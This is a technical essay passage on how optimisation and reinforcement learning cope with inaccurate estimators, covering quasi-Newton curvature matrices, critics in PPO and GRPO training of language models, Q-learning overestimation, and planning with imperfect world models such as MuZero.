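Powell's construction depends on a variable that the method never moves, but the same thing happens in less contrived problems. Mannel, in *On the convergence of the Broyden–like method and the Broyden–like matrices*, ran Broyden's method on several systems of equations with 1,000 digits of precision. The matrices appeared to converge every time, but never to the true one. The step directions always approached a single line, so late in a run the method gained almost no information about any other direction. The errors can also be small. When Conn and colleagues ran BFGS on five functions of three variables until the gradient was below about 10⁻²⁸, the largest error in the matrix was between 0.0003 and 0.002,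 and it had stopped shrinking long before the gradient did.

### When the matrix does converge

Some update rules recover the true Hessian if the steps are varied enough. The symmetric rank-one update (SR1) adds the simplest symmetric correction that satisfies the secant equation:

$$B_{k+1} = B_k + \frac{r_k r_k^{\top}}{r_k^{\top} s_k}, \qquad r_k = y_k - B_k s_k$$

On a quadratic function, n steps in independent directions give the exact Hessian, however the method chose them, as long as the denominator is never zero. Conn and colleagues extended this to other smooth functions. They assumed that the points converge, that the method skips updates with a very small denominator and does so only finitely often, and that every stretch of some fixed number of steps contains n steps whose directions stay clearly independent. The last assumption resembles what control engineers call persistent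 excitation. Under these assumptions, the matrices converge to the Hessian at the limit point, and converge faster when the points do.

In their line-search runs on the same five functions, the largest error of the SR1 matrix was at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. SR1 does no better than BFGS when the steps don't cover every direction. In the run from (1, 0), for example, r is zero, so SR1 also leaves the second curvature at 1.

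Even when coverage is good enough to identify the true matrix, an update rule may fail to recover it. Conn and colleagues also generated points that approached a known minimum from random directions and applied several update rules to the same points. When the points converged superlinearly, the largest errors were below 10⁻²⁴ for SR1, between 0.001 and 0.05 for BFGS, and above 300 in the worst case for DFP.

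### Checking each step against the true function

Practical software would reject the jump from (0, 1) to (0, −99) because it evaluates f to check a proposed step. A line search keeps the direction and adjusts the length. In the example, a search that halves the step until f falls enough would halve it six times and stop at (0, −0.5625), where f is about 15.8. BFGS then measures the correct curvature, and the next full step reaches the minimum.

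A trust-region method instead limits the length of each step and compares the actual fall in f with the fall that the quadratic model predicted. With a limit of 100, the model predicts that the step from (0, 1) will lower f by 5,000, which is impossible because f is 50 there and never negative. The step would actually raise f by 490,000. In the version that *Quasi-Newton Methods* describes, the method rejects the step and halves the limit, but still uses the gradient at the rejected point to update the matrix. In this example, the SR1 update makes the second curvature exactly right, and the next proposed step goes from (0, 1) to the minimum.

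A line search also affects the quality of the matrix. The usual Wolfe conditions require that f fall by enough and that its slope along the search direction rise sufficiently. Under these conditions, BFGS tends to correct, within a few steps, any curvature error that slows it down. DFP is worse at this, which is probably why it performs worse in practice. If the curvature of f lies between two positive bounds, BFGS with such a line search reaches the minimum from any starting point and with any initial matrix with positive curvature in every direction. Without these bounds on f, convergence isn't guaranteed, and in some examples BFGS cycles forever near a few points where the gradient isn't zero.

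These methods can tolerate a poor matrix partly because everything else they use is exact. Na, Dereziński and Mahoney (2022), in *Hessian Averaging in Stochastic Newton Methods Achieves Superlinear Convergence*, studied a version of Newton's method whose Hessian estimates contain random noise. Averaging the estimates from all past steps gave superlinear convergence with high probability, without more computation per step. But their method still computes f and its gradient exactly, and a line search ensures that f never rises. They note that if f and its gradient were noisy too, the line search would need a looser test and f could sometimes rise.

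### How far the analogy with critics goes

Like a critic, a curvature matrix gets its data from the system's own behavior. Both can become accurate only where the system goes, so a successful run is weak evidence that they are accurate elsewhere. The function f is a narrow valley with 100 times as much curvature in one direction as in the other, but someone who took the final matrix from the run at (1, 0) as a description of f would conclude that it is a round bowl.

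But the matrix does less than many critics do, because it only adjusts a gradient that is already correct. If full steps converge to a point and the matrix B stays bounded, the gradient there must be zero, because the gradient equals −B s and the step s shrinks to zero. A wrong matrix can still make the method slow or unstable. In soft actor-critic, by contrast, the critic supplies the gradient itself, so its errors can change where training ends up.

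Checking is also much harder in reinforcement learning. A quasi-Newton optimizer can evaluate f at a proposed point before moving there. To check a policy update this way, developers would have to run the new policy many times and average the noisy returns. PPO's clipping restrains updates but doesn't test whether the true return improved. In language-model training with a reward model, a direct test would require new human judgments.

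Finally, f stays the same throughout the run, so the theorem can compare every matrix with a single H\*. But a critic's correct values change with the policy, so an unchanged critic that was accurate along the policy's earlier path can become wrong there.

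## Actor-critic learning with an inaccurate critic

Researchers who compared critics' estimates with true values, in simulated robots and language models, have often found large errors even though the policies trained with those critics improved a great deal. More accurate critics usually led to even better policies, and some algorithms fail when the critic is bad.

### Simulated robots

Ilyas and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of critic error, using PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that also limits the size of each policy update. Their walking robot's critic made predictions close to the actual returns on the states in its training batch, and the 50% error appeared only on new data. The error on new data matters more, because PPO normally computes a batch's advantages before the critic trains on that batch.

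The gradient estimates were poor too. Each policy update used about 2,000 state-action pairs. The researchers also computed a much more precise gradient for the same policy from up to ten million pairs. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With 2,000 pairs the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It fell as training went on and was lower for a humanoid robot than for simpler ones, but the robots kept improving.

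Many poor gradients can add up to a good one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximate formula for the expected similarity between an estimated gradient and the true one:

$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

B is the number of trajectories in the batch, each a complete run of the task. The noise scale ν measures how much the gradient estimates vary relative to the size of their average. The alignment c is the similarity between that average and the true gradient, and equals 1 if there is no bias. With c = 1, ν = 9,900 and B = 100, the similarity between the batch's estimate and the true gradient is only 0.1. But 100 such updates use 10,000 trajectories, and a batch of that size has a similarity of 0.71. If the policy changes little over those updates, their sum can point in roughly the right direction even though most of them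 are nearly useless individually. More data doesn't reduce bias, so no batch size can raise the similarity above c.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured the noise with the critic, with a baseline of zero, and with a far more accurate value function fitted to five million state-action pairs. The accurate function reduced the noise substantially, while the critic reduced it only a little at the usual batch size. Yet the critic was useful despite its large errors, since robots trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

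These runs used λ = 0.95, so the critic supplied part of the training targets as well as the baseline, and its errors could bias the updates. The similarity measurements wouldn't reveal such a bias, because the more precise gradient came from the same kind of advantage estimates.

### Measuring a language model's critic

A language model can restart from any point in an answer if it receives the text so far as input. Researchers use this to estimate the true value of a partial answer. They let the same policy write many continuations of it and average the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average estimates the policy's success rate from that point.

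Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, trained DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model for mathematics, with PPO on competition problems. They sampled 256 continuations per reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03. The critic looked good by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, where 1 is perfect.

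They then sampled five possible next steps from a point in an answer and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, it did little better than chance (one in five). Its errors also grew toward the end of an answer. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorized the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalized poorly to the more varied later ones.

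Both results can be true because problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognizes which half a problem belongs to, but ignores everything the model writes, has an explained variance of 0.81 even though it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. True values often jumped or dropped sharply within an answer while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. As training went on, the critic became better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Part of the explanation lies in the training target. With γ = λ = 1 and one reward R at the end, every token in an answer has the same target.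 For predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (v_t - R)^2 \;=\; (\bar v - R)^2 \;+\; \text{variance of the predictions}$$

The last term penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer, including correct variation. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, because the prediction with the lowest expected error at each point is the true value. In practice, the critic trains on each partial answer only once or a few times, and neighboring positions have nearly identical inputs, so a flat prediction is easy to learn. The PPO run still raised the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 18.0% to 37.6%.

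Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic at least gets the direction right when the value changes over the course of an answer. They marked nine points in each answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each. They repeated this at five stages of training, each time with eight answers to each of 64 problems. The total was about 5.9 million continuations, including the runs with their own method. Sign accuracy is the share of intervals between neighboring points in which the critic's estimate moves in the same direction as the value estimated from the continuations.

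The PPO critic's sign accuracy started at 50.34%, about chance, and fell to 45.91%. In one answer, a false statement that an equation had only one solution lowered the success rate by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. During this training, PPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%.

Some of the disagreement comes from sampling error in the measured values, which pulls any critic's score toward 50%. A value estimated from 128 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.044. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, keeping only changes larger than one standard error raised a standard critic's accuracy from 50.5% to just 51.2%.

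### Why the policy still improves

PPO used λ = 1 in these experiments, so the estimated advantage of a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the token.

Suppose a model reaches a point in a problem where it takes a good step half the time and a bad step half the time. It then solves the problem 90% of the time after the good step and 10% of the time after the bad one. The true value before the step is 0.5, so the good step has an advantage of +0.4 and the bad step −0.4. With λ = 1 and a correct estimate of 0.5 before the step, the good step's estimated advantage averages 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, whatever the critic predicts after the step.

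If the estimate before the step is wrong, say 0.8, the averages become +0.1 and −0.7, both too low by 0.3. Like any other baseline, a shift shared by all actions doesn't change the expected gradient. The update still favors the good step by the same amount on average, although it may be noisier.

A wrong critic estimate after the step affects the step's estimated advantage only when λ is below 1. The table gives the good step's average estimated advantage when the critic is correct before the step but may be wrong after it. For simplicity, each step is a single token, and the critic's prediction stays constant from the end of the step to the end of the answer.

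| Critic's prediction after the good step | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95, 10 tokens before the end | λ = 0.95, 100 tokens before the end | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.50 (flat) | +0.40 | +0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 (wrong direction) | +0.40 | +0.22 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With λ = 0.95, a critic whose value estimates move in the wrong direction does limited damage near the end of an answer, where the real reward has a large weight. But a hundred tokens from the end, the average update makes the policy less likely to take a good step.

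PPO has failed in this way on long chains of reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces the failure to a critic that is biased from the start and a reward signal that fades before it reaches the early tokens. *VAPO* (2025) reports collapsing answer lengths and falling performance, and attributes them to the common practice of starting the critic from a copy of the reward model, which was trained for a different task. Both methods first train the critic until it fits the initial policy. They then compute the critic's targets with λ = 1, so that its errors no longer feed into its training. The policy can still use a lower λ, such as 0.95.

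Setting λ to 1 everywhere would remove this bias from the imperfect critic, but the extra noise can reduce performance more than the bias did. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, compared λ values of 0.95 and 1 on three simulated robot tasks. Raising λ to 1 cut PPO's average return from 2,528 to 1,432 on a walking task and from 4,489 to 2,604 on a running task. Results varied widely between runs, but the return also fell on the third task.

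### Doing without a critic

GRPO has no critic, so comparing it with methods that have one is a direct test of how much a language model's critic contributes. The table gives average percentage scores on mathematics benchmarks from experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues. TPPO is their version of PPO with a more accurate critic.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
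| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 11.6 | 16.3 | 19.0 | 19.9 |

GRPO did slightly better than PPO on both Qwen models and clearly better on Llama. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, GRPO did better with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and PPO did better with the 8-billion one. The standard critic therefore can't have been essential to the large gains over the starting models. Both methods use an automatic check of the final answer as a training signal.

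This is consistent with the poor results of robots trained without a baseline, because GRPO still has a baseline, the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem. That average is the same for every step of an answer, but it is higher for easy problems than for hard ones. Separating easy problems from hard ones is also what the PPO critics did best.

Whether a critic helps depends on how much data each update uses. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their formula predicts that a critic will help when batches are small and noise is the main problem, but may hurt when batches are large and bias is the main problem. For example, if PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400, then with 16 trajectories per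 update, PPO's expected similarity to the true gradient is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20. With 4,096 trajectories, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two methods are equal at about 430 trajectories.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic once each update used 1,024 answers. Versions of PPO that gave the real reward more weight tied with GRPO at large batch sizes. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led until the batch reached 2,048 trajectories, though each setting was trained only once. On the hardest robot task, with 200 actions per run, the versions of PPO that relied less on their critics were still ahead at 65,536 trajectories per update, the largest size tested.

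Unlike most critics, these received information hidden from the policy. In mathematics, this included the correct answer and a worked solution. The results may therefore overstate how much an ordinary critic helps. Wei and colleagues conclude that critics help mainly when compute is limited. With large batches, GRPO performs about as well on the language tasks without a critic.

### Better critics and better policies

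Wang, Zhang and Gao challenge the idea that critic errors don't matter. They argue that accurate value estimation, rather than the limit on the size of policy updates, explains most of PPO's advantage over simpler methods. With common settings, PPO makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 samples in minibatches of 64, so its critic gets 320 updates per batch. The plain policy gradient method updates each network once per batch. They kept that method's single policy update but gave its critic more updates.

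With 50 or more critic updates per batch, the plain method matched PPO on three robot tasks and beat it on two harder ones. With one critic update, it did much worse. The number of policy updates stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the extra critic updates made the difference. It also shows that a critic can be too inaccurate to support good learning, even when it is used mainly to reduce noise and supply part of the targets.

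Their measurements don't show that the better critics were accurate everywhere. The researchers compared predictions with returns only at the start of each run, and they kept the sign of the difference, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel. The average error at the start could be near zero even if errors later in the run were large. They also limit their conclusion to continuous control, where a robot sets its motors to any value in a range.

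In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) periodically made several copies of the critic, added random noise to the copies' parameters, and kept whichever version predicted returns best. This requires no extra experience from the environment. Over 25 runs per method on five robot tasks, it raised PPO's average return by 26%. The new critics had lower errors on fresh data, and the gradient estimates agreed with one another more closely. On a four-legged robot, PPO with the original critic still learned a working policy, with a return of 4,333, but the search raised the return by about a quarter, to 5,403.

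For language models, Kazemnejad and colleagues developed VinePPO, a version of PPO that replaces the critic with value estimates from nine sampled continuations at each step. Only the advantage estimates changed, so the comparison with PPO isolates their effect. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both mathematics datasets. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates. Sampling the continuations made each update up to twice as slow, so VinePPO reached that accuracy only about 1.5 times faster. In a smaller model, accuracy improved when the number of continuations rose from one to three, and again from three to nine. The estimates are unbiased for any number of continuations, so this improvement must come from lower noise.

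TPPO keeps a learned critic but changes how it represents values. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value of a partial answer is its probability of success, and each new token changes the odds of success according to Bayes' rule. For example, if the odds are even and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. These changes add up on a logarithmic scale, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as an ordinary critic.

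TPPO gave Qwen3-8B-Base a final score of 45.9, compared with 37.5 for PPO. PPO with the standard critic achieved about 63% of TPPO's improvement. The model still learned with this inaccurate critic, but its score was well below the best result available from the same rewards and training problems.

Even TPPO's critic evaluated individual steps poorly. In the test with a fixed policy, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same type of loss. During full training, it outperformed the PPO critic by a larger margin, 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four stages. Its estimates were also closer to the sampled values at every position that Wang, Li and colleagues checked on test problems.

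TPPO's estimated advantages also reportedly had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's in the later stages of training. This may have less to do with tracking steps than it seems. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, subtracting any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 from the reward gives the correct sign. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, but a standard critic's can fall outside it. If a standard critic predicts 1.1 for a correct answer, training discourages that answer. Limiting a standard critic to the same range and changing its loss did improve PPO, but TPPO still scored higher, so the limit explains only part of the gain.

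Other changes to the critic have helped. Li and colleagues trained it on only three widely spaced positions per answer instead of every token. Its predictions became less flat, its errors fell by 11% to 36% depending on the position, and the policy improved. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) combined several measures, including limiting predictions to the range of the reward. With one answer per problem, its method matched or beat one that, like GRPO, compares groups of answers. A reliable critic can therefore avoid much of the sampling that critic-free methods need.

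Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters with a critic of 0.6 billion. The small critic was often inaccurate, yet the policy improved well beyond its starting point, though less than with a full-size critic. Adding a second small critic helped little when both trained on the same data, because their predictions were almost identical. When each trained on different answers to the same problems, the average of their predictions guided the policy much better. Two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each trained a 14-billion-parameter policy better than standard PPO did.

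### When the policy maximizes the critic

In all these methods, real rewards feed directly into the policy's updates. Critic errors are more dangerous in algorithms that choose actions or train the policy by maximizing the critic's estimate. DQN and other forms of Q-learning also do this in the critic's training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) identifies this maximization as the source of systematic overestimation.

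The overestimation comes from selecting the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With two actions, the highest averages 0.56. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower limit on the bias in a simple environment and finds that it grows with the number of actions and the amount of noise.

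Bootstrapping makes the bias accumulate. Suppose every reward is zero, every state offers the same ten actions, and fresh errors of this size enter each target. If γ is 0.99, the estimates settle at the number q for which

$$q = 0.99\,(q + 1.54)$$

This gives a q of about 152, although every true value is 0. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports such an experiment, which added zero-mean noise to the estimates inside the targets. Q-learning, which takes the maximum over actions, learned faster than a method that averages over the policy's own actions, but its estimates settled above the optimal values.

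An error of 152 shared by every action would do no harm, but a critic tends to overrate some states and actions more than others, and a policy trained to maximize the critic's estimates tends to favor those. Trying an overrated action can correct the mistake, since the real reward is added to the critic's training data. This correction takes time, and it never happens if the system learns only from recorded experience.

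Double DQN reduces the bias by using one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. If the first copy overrates an action by chance, the second might not. But the two copies are closely related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* describes the remedy as partial.

In robot control, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains the policy to find actions with high estimates by following the critic's slope. Its successor TD3 adds three safeguards. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the targets, updates the policy less often than the critics, and adds noise to the action in the target so that a narrow peak in the estimates has less effect. In Marchesini and Amato's experiments, TD3 earned more than DDPG on all five tasks, with a return of 4,003 against DDPG's 1,060 on the four-legged robot. Their search for better critics improved DDPG by 29% on average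 and TD3 by 19%, so the safeguards reduced the damage from critic errors but did not remove it.

Taking the lower of two estimates often makes the critic too pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is usually the safer mistake because underestimation may slow the policy's improvement, while overestimation can drive the policy toward actions that only appear valuable. The difference arises because a policy that maximizes the critic's estimates favors overrated actions and avoids underrated ones.

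Recent work still treats overestimation as an open problem. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives limits on its size and proposes lowering each target by an amount that depends on how uncertain the critic's estimates are. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overestimation persists in TD3 and similar algorithms. It also cites an opposing view that these algorithms push too weakly toward high-value actions and would benefit from greedier estimates. Too much pessimism may therefore keep the policy from good actions that it has rarely tried.

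The same critic can be safe for one use and unsafe for another. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment with a language model and its critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics. The researchers froze the critic, calibrated its predictions, and continued training the model with those predictions as the only reward. The model at first outperformed PPO with real rewards, then lost the gain. When they reduced the critic's output to pass or fail, the model matched ordinary PPO on answers of up to 5,120 tokens. A likely reason is that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the policy gains nothing by raising the critic's estimate of an answer that already passes.

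## Planning with an inaccurate world model

A planner chooses actions by maximizing a learned model's predictions, so the model's errors can directly affect what the planner does. The planner can still perform well when the model mispredicts many situations, because few of those predictions affect the choice of action, and the planner can observe the real result of each step and plan again.

### From predictions to actions

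Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied a planner called PETS in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. One of its tasks was CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. At every step, PETS scores 400 sequences of 25 actions with its world model, then draws new sequences similar to the best 40. After five rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

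Developers usually train a world model to maximize likelihood, the probability it assigns to the next states that actually occurred. Likelihood measures one-step accuracy averaged over the data, so a model can score well and still be wrong at the one moment that decides the outcome. A model of limited size may also use much of its capacity on details that don't affect the reward. Small errors also compound over many steps. If a deviation really grows by 10% per step and the model predicts 12%, each one-step prediction is off by less than 2%, but the prediction for 25 steps ahead is 57% too high.

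There is a guarantee that links one-step accuracy to control, but it is weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the difference between a policy's expected return in the model and in reality:

$$|J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big)$$

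R_max is the largest possible reward. The model error ε_m is the model's average one-step error on data collected by the original policy. The policy shift ε_π is an upper limit on how far the new policy departs from the original in any state. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a model error of 0.0001, the first term alone is 140, although no policy can earn more than 100. The policy shift remains in the bound even if the model is perfect on its data, because a different policy can reach situations that the data doesn't cover.

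### Objective mismatch

World models are trained to maximize likelihood, but planners use them to earn reward. Lambert and colleagues called this difference objective mismatch and measured its effects on CartPole and on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each of 1,000 CartPole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, they compared the likelihood that the model gave to a set of recorded transitions with the average reward over ten trials in which the planner used the model.

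Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behavior tended to lead to higher reward, but there were many exceptions. Likelihood had no clear relationship to reward when the recordings covered the whole range of states. A model's accuracy in states that a good controller never visits is a poor predictor of how well the model will work for control.

Longer training can improve a model's likelihood on held-out data while making control worse. The researchers trained CartPole models on data from across the state space and tested the planner after each pass through the data. With models that predict a probability distribution, the planner's reward peaked and later fell, while the held-out likelihood was still slowly improving after 500 passes.

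They also altered a model to separate likelihood from reward. The planner earned a reward of 176 with the original CartPole model, close to the maximum of about 180. An evolutionary search then adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly from 4.827, so a developer who checked only the likelihood would have preferred the altered model. Along an expert run, the two models led to similar planned actions except at a peak around step 25. Because the search deliberately looked for a bad model, this result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

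One possible remedy is to give more weight to errors near the best path, which improved control when the training set was small. But training only on points very close to that path made control worse, because real runs stray from it and the model then has to predict what happens nearby. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

### Value equivalence

A planner needs its model to give the right values, which is possible even when the predicted states are wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise using the Bellman update, a basic step in computing a policy's value. It takes a function v that assigns a number to every state and replaces the number for state s with

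$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here A is an action chosen by the policy π, and S′ is the state that follows. Repeating the update from any starting function leads to the policy's true values. A learned model's version of the update uses the model's predicted rewards and next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

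Suppose an action always leads to state B, but the model predicts A or C with equal probability.

| Next state | Value | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average value of the next state is 5 under both the correct model and the wrong one. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, both updates give 4.5, so the two models are equivalent for these values. However, the wrong model has the worst possible likelihood, because it assigns zero probability to what always happens. If the value of C later rises to 20, the wrong model gives an update of 9.9, while the correct one still gives 4.5.

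In less artificial cases, the model leaves something out. For example, a driving-game model without clouds gives the right updates for any value function that doesn't depend on them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents being able to leave out irrelevant parts of the environment as an advantage over conventional training, which may model them anyway.

Each additional policy or value function can rule out some wrong models. In the example, the three probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves two unknowns. The original values and the values with C at 20 each give one equation, so only the true probabilities satisfy all three constraints. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the policies cover every action in every state and the functions are varied enough, the only equivalent model is the true one. Fewer wrong models will therefore work for a system with many different goals, and some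 theorems go further and show that general competence requires an accurate world model.

They also proved that training for likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the learner could represent one. In experiments with small grid tasks, they trained models of limited size on data from random behavior. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when they were very small. Training for value equivalence also worked better with neural networks on a version of CartPole. Value equivalence was the most common approach in the 46 papers on objective mismatch that Wei, Lambert and colleagues reviewed.

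### MuZero on unfamiliar policies

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is the best-known system with a model of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using the actual rules of the game, which MuZero replaces with a learned model. A neural network turns the current observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, the model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. It also predicts a value and a policy from each hidden state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this an abstract, value-equivalent model, because training matches these predictions to rewards and search results and the model doesn't have to reconstruct the screen or board.

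*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 30 agents each on CartPole and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were nearly exact a step or two ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

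The model was worse at evaluating other behavior. The researchers ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely MuZero was to choose it, and the model's errors were larger for the less likely sequences. They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This limits planning, because a model that can't accurately evaluate a better policy gives the planner little help in finding it.

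MuZero's search usually avoids these errors because it favors actions that the policy network already considers likely. It builds a tree of possible futures, and at each point it follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here z is the hidden state, Q is the average return found so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), π is the policy network's probability for the action, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N is the total for all actions. The constant c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has made 50 tries, 40 of them on an action to which the policy network gives a probability of 0.9, and has never tried another action whose probability is 0.01. The second term is about 0.19 for the likely action and 0.09 for the unlikely one. The search will choose the unlikely action over the likely one only if its Q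 is at least 0.11 higher.

He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model supports planning when the policy network doesn't guide the search. They gave every action the same probability in the search and replaced MuZero's value predictions with the results of random play inside the model. This search failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. On CartPole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the policy network's guidance, searching with the learned model gave a limited improvement over the policy network alone on CartPole and Lunar Lander, and none on Breakout.

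These findings may not apply to systems with additional training objectives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such system, EfficientZero, which also trains the model to predict the hidden state that the network computes from the next real observation.

### What the search contributes

If MuZero's model is this limited, planning with it must help in some way other than finding entirely new policies. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines the uses of planning separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives median scores, with 0 for an untrained policy and 100 for the full system.

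| How the system uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mainly by producing better training targets and more useful experience. After training, the policy network didn't need search on most tasks, although search remained important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum. Planning two steps ahead during training was often almost as good as planning deeper. A version of the model trained to reconstruct observations was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of results was the same.

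A planner with a perfect world model can still fail if its critic is inaccurate. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy network's probabilities and then picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. With the simulator, the remaining source of error was the value network, which was probably least accurate for actions the policy rarely took.

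### Replanning and real trials

A planner that observes the real state after each step can correct for many of its model's errors. Suppose a controller has to bring a position x to 0. Its model predicts that a push of size u moves x by u, but the push really moves it by ku. The planner always pushes by −x, so after one step the position is

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - k)\,x_t$$

With k = 0.5, the first push from x = 10 ends at 5, although the model predicted 0. A planner that made no further observations would stop there. If it replans after each push, the distance halves each time and is about 0.01 after ten steps. Someone who saw only the final position would have no reason to suspect that the model is wrong by a factor of two.

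The distance shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. The model can exaggerate the effect of a push by any factor, and replanning will still work, only more slowly. But if the model predicts less than half of the real effect, or gets the direction wrong, replanning makes the distance grow. The quasi-Newton step from (0, 1) to (0, −99) overshot in the same way, with k = 100. Replanning also can't fix an irreversible mistake, such as a push in Sokoban that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

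*Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) applies a similar idea to complete trials. The algorithm runs the current policy on the real system and records the result. It then adds a correction to its inaccurate model at each time step, so that the model reproduces the recorded run exactly. It uses the corrected model only to choose a direction in which to change the policy, and runs further real trials to determine how far to go.

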